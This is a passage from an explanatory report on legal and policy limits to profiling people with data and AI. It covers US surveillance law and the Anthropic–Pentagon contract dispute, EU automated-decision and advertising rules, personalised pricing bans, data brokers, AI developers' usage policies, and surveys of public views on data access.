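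Since 2024 a government policy has required intelligence agencies to take more care with "sensitive" purchased data. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of personal information about Americans or shows their pattern of life. Just Security points out that the policy does not list location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court requires a warrant to compel its disclosure.

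The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The US House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill with similar limits, is still pending.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. A special court approved the programme's rules once a year. The programme also collected Americans' messages with those foreigners, which analysts could later search. Reformers in both parties want to require a warrant for those searches, while intelligence officials argue that this would slow urgent investigations.

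The Section 702 surveillance authority lapsed at midnight on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. The practical effect is disputed, partly because surveillance the court has already approved can generally continue until that approval expires, which may take up to a year.

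In November some members of Congress tried to revive the authority before the newly elected Congress took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because a renewal in early 2027 would be "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, also wanted to act before the new Congress took over. Privacy advocates accused Himes and Warner of ignoring the voters. Himes's remark supports part of their complaint, since he expected the incoming members to insist on changes.

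### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply the tools can set limits in their contracts where the law has none. Anthropic tried this when it supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

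In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

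Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formalised the label on 3 March. A day later, the official whose memo had justified it wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

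Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Label under a law on military systems, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Label under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First decision | Blocked the measures in March | Declined to suspend the label in April |
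| Ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

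The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other label. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the hearing in May, where one of the two judges who later formed the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

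That September ruling is the latest, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. But a win for Anthropic would not settle what the military may do with Americans' data, since the case is about how the government may treat a supplier.

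In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with other suppliers (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. One of its officials said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which could be disastrous during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over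 lawful military uses. The Pentagon's technology chief said the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans, so a contract need not repeat the ban.

Anthropic replied that the law was written before AI made such surveillance cheap. Amodei's example was that the government is allowed to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The company also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the task and might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

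The technology chief's assurance depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Just Security argues that the government does not count purchased data or foreign intelligence programmes that sweep up Americans' messages. If so, the military could buy the locations of millions of Americans, use a model to find those who attended a protest, and still say truthfully that it conducts no mass domestic surveillance. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement that its deal bans the practice.

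Cost used to limit such searches. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights activists and opponents of the war. In the Hacker News experiment, an AI agent tried to identify each anonymous writer for one to four dollars. At that price, an agency could make 100,000 attempts for $100,000 to $400,000. Many of the results would be wrong. Just Security warns that analysts may trust them anyway, since missing a real threat could be worse for an analyst than pursuing a false one.

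Anthropic's argument about the law is stronger than its remedy of setting its own limits on the military. It could not check whether the military respected those limits, and the Pentagon replaced it within months. A company can also choose to permit mass surveillance, or drop a ban on it when its owners or finances change. The Pentagon's case has a similar weakness, because the executive branch writes many of the rules that define "lawful" and can change them without asking Congress.

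The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that people's privacy should not depend on a few powerful people in companies or government. On this view, Congress should decide what data agencies may buy and analyse, and courts should enforce those rules. Such rules would bind every supplier and administration equally. But Congress has not acted, and until it does, contract terms may be one of the few limits available, even if they are unreliable.

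### The June 2026 memorandum

A president can quickly change the rules agencies must follow when they use AI for national security. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework of safeguards for such systems. Just Security considers them an important step, but one that left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

President Trump cancelled both on 5 June 2026 and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and the laws that protect Americans' privacy, but gives no details of how. A framework with specific safeguards was due in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the administration has issued it.

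Another presidential memorandum, issued in 2025 on domestic terrorism, makes the gap more important. According to Just Security, the memorandum is broad enough to justify investigating organisations for views such as anti-capitalism. A government can use a model to search for people with such views, and language models already infer Americans' party allegiance fairly well from posts about other subjects.

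### China's rules for state bodies

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles European data protection law and explicitly covers state bodies. They may process personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require, and they must store it in China. Anyone who uses data to make automated decisions about people must do so transparently and fairly.

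The exemptions are broad. A state body does not need consent to process data it needs for its legal duties. It must normally tell people what it is doing with their data, unless the law requires secrecy or telling them would hinder its work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also cooperate when the police or security services seek data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow strict approval procedures, but the law does not require a judge's warrant.

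A rule that police may collect only the data they need for their work does little if that work is not itself limited. In Xinjiang, police work included finding people whom the authorities considered untrustworthy, so such a rule would have protected few people. Security agencies also have a great deal of freedom in the European Union, where the AI Act excludes national security, and in the United States, where they can buy location data. But Europeans and Americans can challenge their governments in court and sometimes win, as the SyRI and *Carpenter* cases show. When a Chinese state body breaks the data protection law, the law's main remedy is for a higher authority to order it to stop and discipline the officials responsible.

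In 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou used China's COVID-19 health code app to stop people from protesting about frozen bank deposits. They gave red codes, which barred people from travelling, to 1,317 depositors who posed no health risk. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials.

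## Legal limits on companies that profile people

Companies use predictions about people to decide who sees an advertisement, who gets a loan, what a driver pays for insurance and which applicants reach an interview. Some of these decisions affect people as much as a public agency's do. In 2023 Derek Mobley, an American who had applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, sued the company, claiming that its screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. General Motors sold records of its customers' braking and speeding to firms that supply data to insurers, and some drivers blamed those records for higher premiums.

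A law can limit profiling by controlling what data a company may hold or sell, what it may predict, or what it may do with a prediction. Most existing rules control the data or the use of predictions, and very few forbid a company from making a prediction.

### Prices based on personal data

Companies can also use predictions to set prices. To investigate this, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered firms that sell pricing software or advice to hand over documents. Its staff report, FTC (2025), draws on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six firms had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothes shops and online casinos. Their tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases, abandoned shopping carts and mouse movements.

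Customers may not notice such pricing. A shop could charge everyone the same for each product but show more expensive baby thermometers first to someone its software has classed as a new parent. A pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway, and send discount codes to people who might otherwise stop coming. Both examples are hypothetical, because the FTC is not allowed to publish companies' trade secrets.

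Several of the firms claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, while some denied that the tools set individual prices. Lina Khan, who then led the FTC, said in its announcement that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. Her claim went further than the evidence, because papers from firms that sell the software cannot establish what shops did with it.

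Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, closed the study. The FTC now says it learned "nothing about actual pricing decisions" from it (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). In October 2026 the agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain by mid-December how they use personal data to set prices (FTC, 2026). Until then, much of the public evidence comes from journalists. In one investigation, Target's app offered a television for $499 to shoppers inside a store and $599 to those in its car park (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*).

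Setting a separate price for each customer does not harm all of them. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and Ann would pay up to $10 for it and Ben up to $4. If the shop has to charge them the same price, it earns $10 by charging $10 and $8 by charging $4, so it charges $10 and Ben doesn't buy. If it can charge them separately, Ben gets the product and Ann pays no more than before. But if Ben would pay up to $6, the most profitable single price is $6, and separate prices make Ann pay $4 more.

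Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested prices on business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers would lose overall, although more than 60% of them would pay less. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) concluded from the limited research that customers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated.

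The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised prices. It proposes to treat them as probably illegal if shoppers expect a uniform price and the seller does not disclose that the price is personalised, how it was personalised and what types of data were used. Loans and insurance are different, since their prices have always depended on the customer's risk. European law is similar. Since 2022 it has required sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price.

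Some American states have gone further, as FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and JD Supra's *Surveillance Pricing* describe:

| State | Sellers covered | Rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most sellers whose algorithms personalise prices | A notice beside the price that an algorithm set it using personal data | November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | No higher food prices based on personal data | October 2026 |
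| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | No prices based on personal data gathered by tracking technology | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries, including household goods | No price differences based on personal data | August 2027 |

Only New Jersey lets shoppers sue under its ban on prices based on personal data. The New York legislature passed a broader ban in June 2026, which needs the governor's signature (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). New York City's council passed its own ban in November, with fines of up to $1,000 per sale.

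The bans control how companies use data, and all of them allow some discounts. But a discount for some customers is hard to tell apart from a surcharge for others. If a shop raises a price from $10 to $12 and sends a $2 coupon to everyone except its keenest customers, those customers pay more because of their data. Maryland's exception for promotional offers would probably permit this. New Jersey's covers only discounts with public, uniform conditions, so using an algorithm to allocate coupons secretly would break the law. Uber objects that New York City's ban would hurt small restaurants, which use its app to offer discounts based on past orders. The council's speaker replied that the ban does not affect discounts. If she is right, it may have the same gap as Maryland's.

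### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU has a more general rule. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions made solely by automated means, including profiling, if they have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree. The rule covers an automated loan refusal but usually not an ordinary advertisement. According to National Law Review, companies may still make such decisions with the person's consent or when a contract requires it, but must then let the person request a human review.

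For years, credit agencies could avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions because they calculated the scores and left lenders to approve or refuse the loans. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay, and a lender used such a score to refuse a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the lender would have been unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

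The ruling does not ban credit scores. It also leaves open what "strongly" means, so a bank that treats a score as one of many facts may fall outside it. Companies cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee approve what a computer proposes. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because the staff review of the cases was little more than symbolic.

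A company that makes an automated decision about someone must explain it well enough for that person to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The case concerned a woman in Austria whom a phone operator refused a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, but a company could tell her how the result would have changed if her income or address had been different.

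Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company can keep its algorithm from the customer but has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Another objection to disclosure is that applicants who know the rules will game them, though the experiment in Kenya suggests lenders can limit the damage by allowing for this in their models.

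A right to an explanation helps most when a score is wrong. If the score is accurate, an applicant learns why lenders refuse her but still doesn't get a loan. The AI Act also classes credit scoring, hiring tools and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, so its requirements for them are among those postponed to December 2027.

### Sensitive traits and advertising

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent to use such data. The protection also covers data from which these traits can be inferred. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of an official's partner was sensitive because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies even if the inference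 is wrong or the company did not mean to make it. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

A company that used Facebook Likes to guess which men are gay would therefore be handling sensitive data even when it guessed wrongly. But a language model can infer a person's politics from remarks about pop singers and cars, so a literal reading would make almost any large collection of posts sensitive. The Court has not said how strong a clue must be to count as sensitive data.

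Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even with their consent. They also may not show any advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be minors. The rules have applied to all but small platforms since February 2024. That June, after a complaint from campaign groups, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, which could reveal sensitive information about them.

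The ban does not cover advertisements on a newspaper's own website. It is also hard to enforce against algorithms that show an advertisement to whoever is likely to click, because such an algorithm could pick out people of one religion without recording anybody's religion.

Political advertising in the EU has had stricter rules since October 2025. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided themselves, and only after they have given explicit consent specifically for political advertising. This would have ruled out Cambridge Analytica's use of the profiles of its test-takers' friends. Profiling with sensitive data is also banned. The rules restrict how advertisers choose their audience, which is where the persuasion trials suggest that personal data help most. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which also deprives small parties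 of a cheap way to reach voters.

Two parts of the AI Act are unusual because they ban predictions. Since February 2025, one has barred employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The other bars anyone from using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for police. Neither ban covers inferences from text, so a firm that works out employees' moods from their e-mails is restricted only by data protection and employment law.

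### American rules on data brokers

The United States has no general federal law on personal data, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports used for credit, insurance or hiring. It lets people see and correct their files, and requires companies to tell them when a report led to a refusal. Many data brokers say the law does not apply to them because they sell data for other purposes, such as marketing.

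In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed treating brokers that sell data on people's income or debts as credit agencies, which would have limited who could buy the data and for what purpose. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was not necessary or appropriate at that time. About twenty states have general privacy laws, which differ widely. From January 2027, California's rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs.

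The FTC has tried to fill part of the gap with its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2024 it took action against four companies that traded in phone location data: X-Mode, InMarket, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. Its order against Gravy Analytics bars the company from selling or using data about visits to places such as clinics, churches and domestic violence shelters, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The FTC separately barred General Motors for five years from giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies. Each order binds only one company or group, and the FTC can issue it only after the harm has begun.

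Such an order can come too late, as it did with Gravy Analytics. The FTC had alleged that the company handled more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices, and its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government agencies. On 4 January 2025, a month after the FTC announced the order, someone used a stolen key to get into the company's cloud storage. A hacker then posted a sample of the data online. Baptiste Robert, a security researcher, found over 30 million locations in it, including some at the White House and the Kremlin. He could follow individual phones to what appeared to be their owners' homes.

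The sample of data stolen from Gravy Analytics listed thousands of apps, including dating and pregnancy apps. Some of their makers said they had never dealt with the company, which may have obtained the data through automated auctions for advertising space. The theft exposed to criminals the locations of people who had agreed to share them with an app but had never heard of Gravy Analytics, and rules on who may buy data do not protect people once it has been stolen.

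Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has banned brokers from selling large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them. The ban covers, for example, location data from more than 1,000 devices and health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. It applies even if the broker has removed the names, which makes sense because a few locations can easily single someone out. Brokers selling to other foreign buyers must forbid resale to the six countries, but they depend largely on the buyers to comply. The rule does not cover sales within the United States.

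### California's deletion system

Californians can use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. The state opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026, and brokers have had to process the requests since 1 August. They must check for requests at least every 45 days and delete any new data they acquire about the same people. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, reports that more than 300,000 people signed up in the first five months and that the requests go to over 600 brokers. Previously, people had to write to each broker separately. Reporters found that 35 brokers had hidden their deletion pages from search engines.

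The fine is $200 per request for each day a broker fails to delete the data. A broker that ignored 10,000 valid requests for 30 days would owe $60 million, which is enough to matter if the regulator finds out.

It is too early to judge how well the system works. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published in October, says that brokers are processing requests. But the State of California's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* says that status reports can take up to 90 days, so some of the earliest results would not have appeared until the end of October. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers comply.

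Even full compliance would leave a lot of data in place. The system does not reach brokers that fail to register or data a company collected directly from its customers, and it exempts many public records and data covered by the credit reporting law. Like most American rules, it regulates data rather than prediction. California law counts a company's inferences about a person as personal information, so a broker should delete those too. But a company can make new inferences from a few facts, using a model trained on other people.

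### What AI developers forbid

The companies that make language models have rules for customers that ban some predictions the law allows. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including inferring sensitive attributes. It also forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and automating high-stakes decisions on credit, jobs or insurance without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and rating people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent.

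The developers can enforce these rules to some extent because their models run on computers they control. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned users apparently linked to the Chinese government. One had asked for help planning a system to flag Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people by comparing travel bookings with police records. Ordinary profiling is harder to catch because the requests look harmless. A developer can also change its policy at any time, and people profiled by a customer usually cannot tell that the customer broke it.

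Downloadable models are subject to even less control. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so, but Meta cannot see how people use the models on their own computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released models under a standard licence that does not restrict their use. Llama 3.3's results on ChatGPT conversations showed that an open model is good enough for much of this work.

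In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning users who had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a surveillance tool. The users said the tool collected social media posts about protests in Western countries for the Chinese authorities. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, so the ban did not cut off the model that processed the posts.

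## Who should have access: public opinion, proposals and arguments

Laws on profiling differ widely, but all of them depend on someone's view of which uses are acceptable. Pollsters and researchers have surveyed the people whose data could be used, and campaigners and scholars have proposed their own rules.

### National polls

Most Americans object to mass collection of their data but accept the government monitoring a suspect's location. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 US citizens, 59% called the collection of Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, and 20% called it justified. Only 6% thought it always acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's location. Another 60% accepted it when the person was under investigation for a crime, and 22% said it was never acceptable. A quarter said they had held back a post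 or message because the government might be watching.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% of voters saw technology companies as the greater threat to the country, while 47% chose the government. In 2019, 35% chose technology companies and 58% the government. Proposals for a regulator to control these tools also face a lack of public trust. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to use it responsibly.

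The British are more trusting, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of over 30,000 people by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT, 2026), 72% were comfortable with the government using data to find patterns and trends, compared with 54% for businesses. When the question was about using data to make better decisions and deliver services, the figure was 77% for both the government and businesses.

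Opinion varies even more between African countries. Afrobarometer, a survey network, found that 53% of respondents across the continent supported a right to private communication, while 43% would let governments monitor messages to prevent violence. More than two-thirds chose privacy in Zimbabwe, Gabon and Sudan, but about a third or fewer did in Mali, Senegal and Tanzania.

### Experiments that vary the user and the purpose

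A poll question about "data" leaves people to imagine who is using it. Researchers can avoid this by describing a specific use and randomly changing its details. Awasthi, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"*, asked 1,405 Americans to rate their comfort with five such uses of their phone's location data. The table converts the results into shares of people, assuming that 50 in 100 would reach a given level of comfort if the user were a company:

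| Who uses the location data | People in 100 at least as comfortable |
|---|---|
| Family | 80 |
| Emergency services | 76 |
| Doctor | 75 |
| Academic researchers | 63 |
| Local police | 53 (could be chance) |
| A company | 50 |
| Federal agency such as the FBI | 44 |
| Employer | 35 |

Purpose mattered too. People were more comfortable with their data being used to plan footpaths and cycle routes than for advertising, and less comfortable with "monitoring" of their movements for no stated reason. They also preferred less detailed data, such as how often they walk instead of the exact route.

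People disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The researchers predicted each answer on the five-point scale from the scenario and the person's demographics, and were right 30% of the time. Adding the person's general attitudes, such as trust in business and government, raised accuracy to 52%.

Who receives the data may matter less when the data are more intimate. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a study in which 300 people each judged 30 scenarios where someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Getting consent and removing identifying details made sharing more acceptable, but the recipient and the purpose made no significant difference.

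*Public Views on Using Mobile Phone Call Detail Records in Health Research* (Jones, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops with 61 people in Wales. Only two of them knew that health researchers were already using phone companies' call records. At the start, 62% of participants were content to let researchers use their records anonymously, and after hearing about the safeguards, 80% were. When asked about different users, 59% were content to share with academics, 34% with the government, 26% with charities and only two people with insurers. But 35 of the 61 worked or studied at the university running the study or sat on a panel that advised its data projects, which probably raised support for sharing with academics.

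### What Togolese villagers feared

The government of Togo used phone records to choose whom to pay, and researchers later asked people in three rural villages what they thought of such data. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* describes 32 of these people. Most of those who raised a worry were thinking of people they knew. Fourteen mentioned feeling ashamed if others learned they were poor, nine mentioned jealousy if others learned they were doing well, and six mentioned a spouse taking their money. One woman had told only her brother-in-law that her family had gone three days without food.

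Many were content for the distant government to know the same facts. One man explained that officials "can't envy me". A 60-year-old who was less content said that a person with a phone has nowhere to hide, which is close to what privacy scholars fear.

The researchers then read 13 of the villagers four invented scenarios. All 13 wanted the government to use phone records to send money to the poor, and all rejected using them to force the poor to work or to punish people who did not practise a religion. Ten pointed out ways the records could mislead, such as when the money in someone's phone account belongs to someone else.

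These views are weak evidence that villagers trust the state. Participants often thought at first that the interviewers came from the payment programme, which gave them a reason to speak well of it, and a local official had helped to recruit them. The interviews are better evidence of a danger that experts had overlooked. Giving villagers' data to an elder to keep it from the state would expose villagers to the people they fear most.

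### What opinion can and cannot settle

Surveys can show that a use of their data would surprise people, and that they would accept it with better safeguards. The Welsh workshops make it hard for a phone company to claim that its customers knowingly agreed to medical research when they signed their contracts.

When YouGov asked people whether they would give up more privacy if the result was less crime and terrorism, 34% said they would and 38% said they would not. The question assumes a benefit that agencies have seldom demonstrated, and surveys cannot show whether a tool works.

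A use can also be unfair to a minority even when most people approve of it. In the same poll, 24% found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of US citizens, but 36% found it acceptable to monitor that of Muslims. A rule based on these answers would protect Muslim citizens less than other citizens. Rights exist partly to prevent this, so public opinion is a better guide to how an agency should treat data it may lawfully hold than to whose rights it may set aside.

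### Ban certain uses for everyone

The simplest proposal is to ban some uses outright, as the EU has done with certain kinds of social scoring. The best argument for a ban is that it protects people from accurate predictions as well as wrong ones, without anyone having to test the model or trust its user. Critics of decisions based on prediction add that many of their objections would still apply however accurate the predictions became.

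The strongest objection to bans is that the harm often comes from the response to a prediction rather than the prediction itself. A list of people likely to be shot can be used to send them a social worker or a police patrol. Banning the list would stop both, while banning one response requires knowing what the police do with the list. The Togolese villagers could easily separate good uses from bad ones because each scenario stated the government's purpose, but real agencies may hide or change theirs. Bans therefore work best for purposes that are never acceptable, such as detaining people for their religion, though a government that wants to do this is unlikely to ban it.

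### Allow states to use the tools only with independent warrants

Under this proposal, an agency would need a judge's approval before searching or analysing someone's data. The main advantage is that an official outside the agency sees the reasons beforehand, and the application leaves a record that a court can examine later. The proposal also matches the view of most Americans in the YouGov poll, who accept tracking when there is an investigation.

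To be effective, the rule would have to cover data purchases. The digital rights group EFF reports that US border officials have bought advertising data for surveillance, and that the office overseeing the intelligence agencies has proposed a central marketplace for buying such data.

A harder problem is that a warrant requires grounds to suspect a particular person, while agencies often want to use a model to find suspects. A warrant to search everybody's records would no longer protect individuals, but if judges refused all such searches, the warrant requirement would in effect ban this use of models.

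Judges may also approve nearly every request. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests. Its presiding judge replied that the figure was misleading, because the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications in one three-month period of 2013. Some countries have no independent check. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Govt snooping slows down internet access* cites a report that Zimbabwean law allows officials to intercept private communications without a court warrant.

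### License companies by use

In 2021 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed that companies should need a licence before they use personal data on a large scale. A regulator would license each use separately, so a firm allowed to predict who wants a catalogue could not sell those predictions to employers.

The case for licensing is that a company would have to prove its claims in advance, so its customers would not have to prove harm afterwards. The regulator could require a test on recent customers whose data was not used to train the model, a comparison with a simple baseline, error rates for different groups and a way to challenge decisions. Phone-based credit scores might pass the comparison, since they predicted default better than credit bureau records did in the South American trial. Many models of life outcomes would fail the comparison because a single well-chosen variable predicts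 almost as well.

Opponents argue that licensing favours the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork and influence the regulator. American courts might also reject it as a limit on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A regulator also cannot easily find a small firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Licensing is most practical for banks and insurers, which already need licences and whose customers have a specific decision to complain about when they are refused.

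### Give researchers and charities supervised access

Statistical offices have the most experience of supervised access. Many follow the "Five Safes", a set of questions that British statisticians devised:

- **Project:** does the study serve a public purpose?
- **People:** have the researchers had training and signed an agreement?
- **Data:** have staff removed names and unnecessary details?
- **Setting:** does the work take place on a system from which nobody can copy records?
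- **Outputs:** have staff checked the results for anything that could identify a person, such as a table cell covering only three people?

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission's *DSA data access for researchers* (2025) explains that researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. Researchers who meet these conditions can use public data. To get data that the platform doesn't publish, they must also belong to a research institution and apply to a national regulator. This second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

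The regulator, not the platform, decides whether researchers get access to data. A platform can ask for changes to a request only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Enforcement has begun with public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

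Under "data for good" schemes, companies decide for themselves what to share. The study of how predictable 500,000 people's movements were in Côte d'Ivoire used anonymised records that the phone company Orange gave researchers for a competition in 2012. Meta gives aid organisations maps of how people move after disasters. Such schemes can start quickly, but outsiders depend on the company's goodwill and competence. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track posts.

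The best reason for supervised access is that outsiders cannot check a company's or government's claims without data, as the secrecy around predictive policing and benefit fraud models showed. The strongest objection is that supervision controls the records but not what people learn from them. Within about a year of the 2013 study of Facebook Likes, a company working for Cambridge Analytica was using a similar method. Members of the British public had a similar concern in *Let's talk AI* (Waind, Porter and Kashef, 2026), a consultation about AI in secure research systems. The safeguards reassured them about personal privacy but not about misuse.

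A charity that gives out money also needs to take away a list of people to pay. Secure rooms are designed to prevent this, and researchers who use them take out only tables without names. Supervising a charity therefore means controlling what happens to the list.

### Widen access for poorer countries

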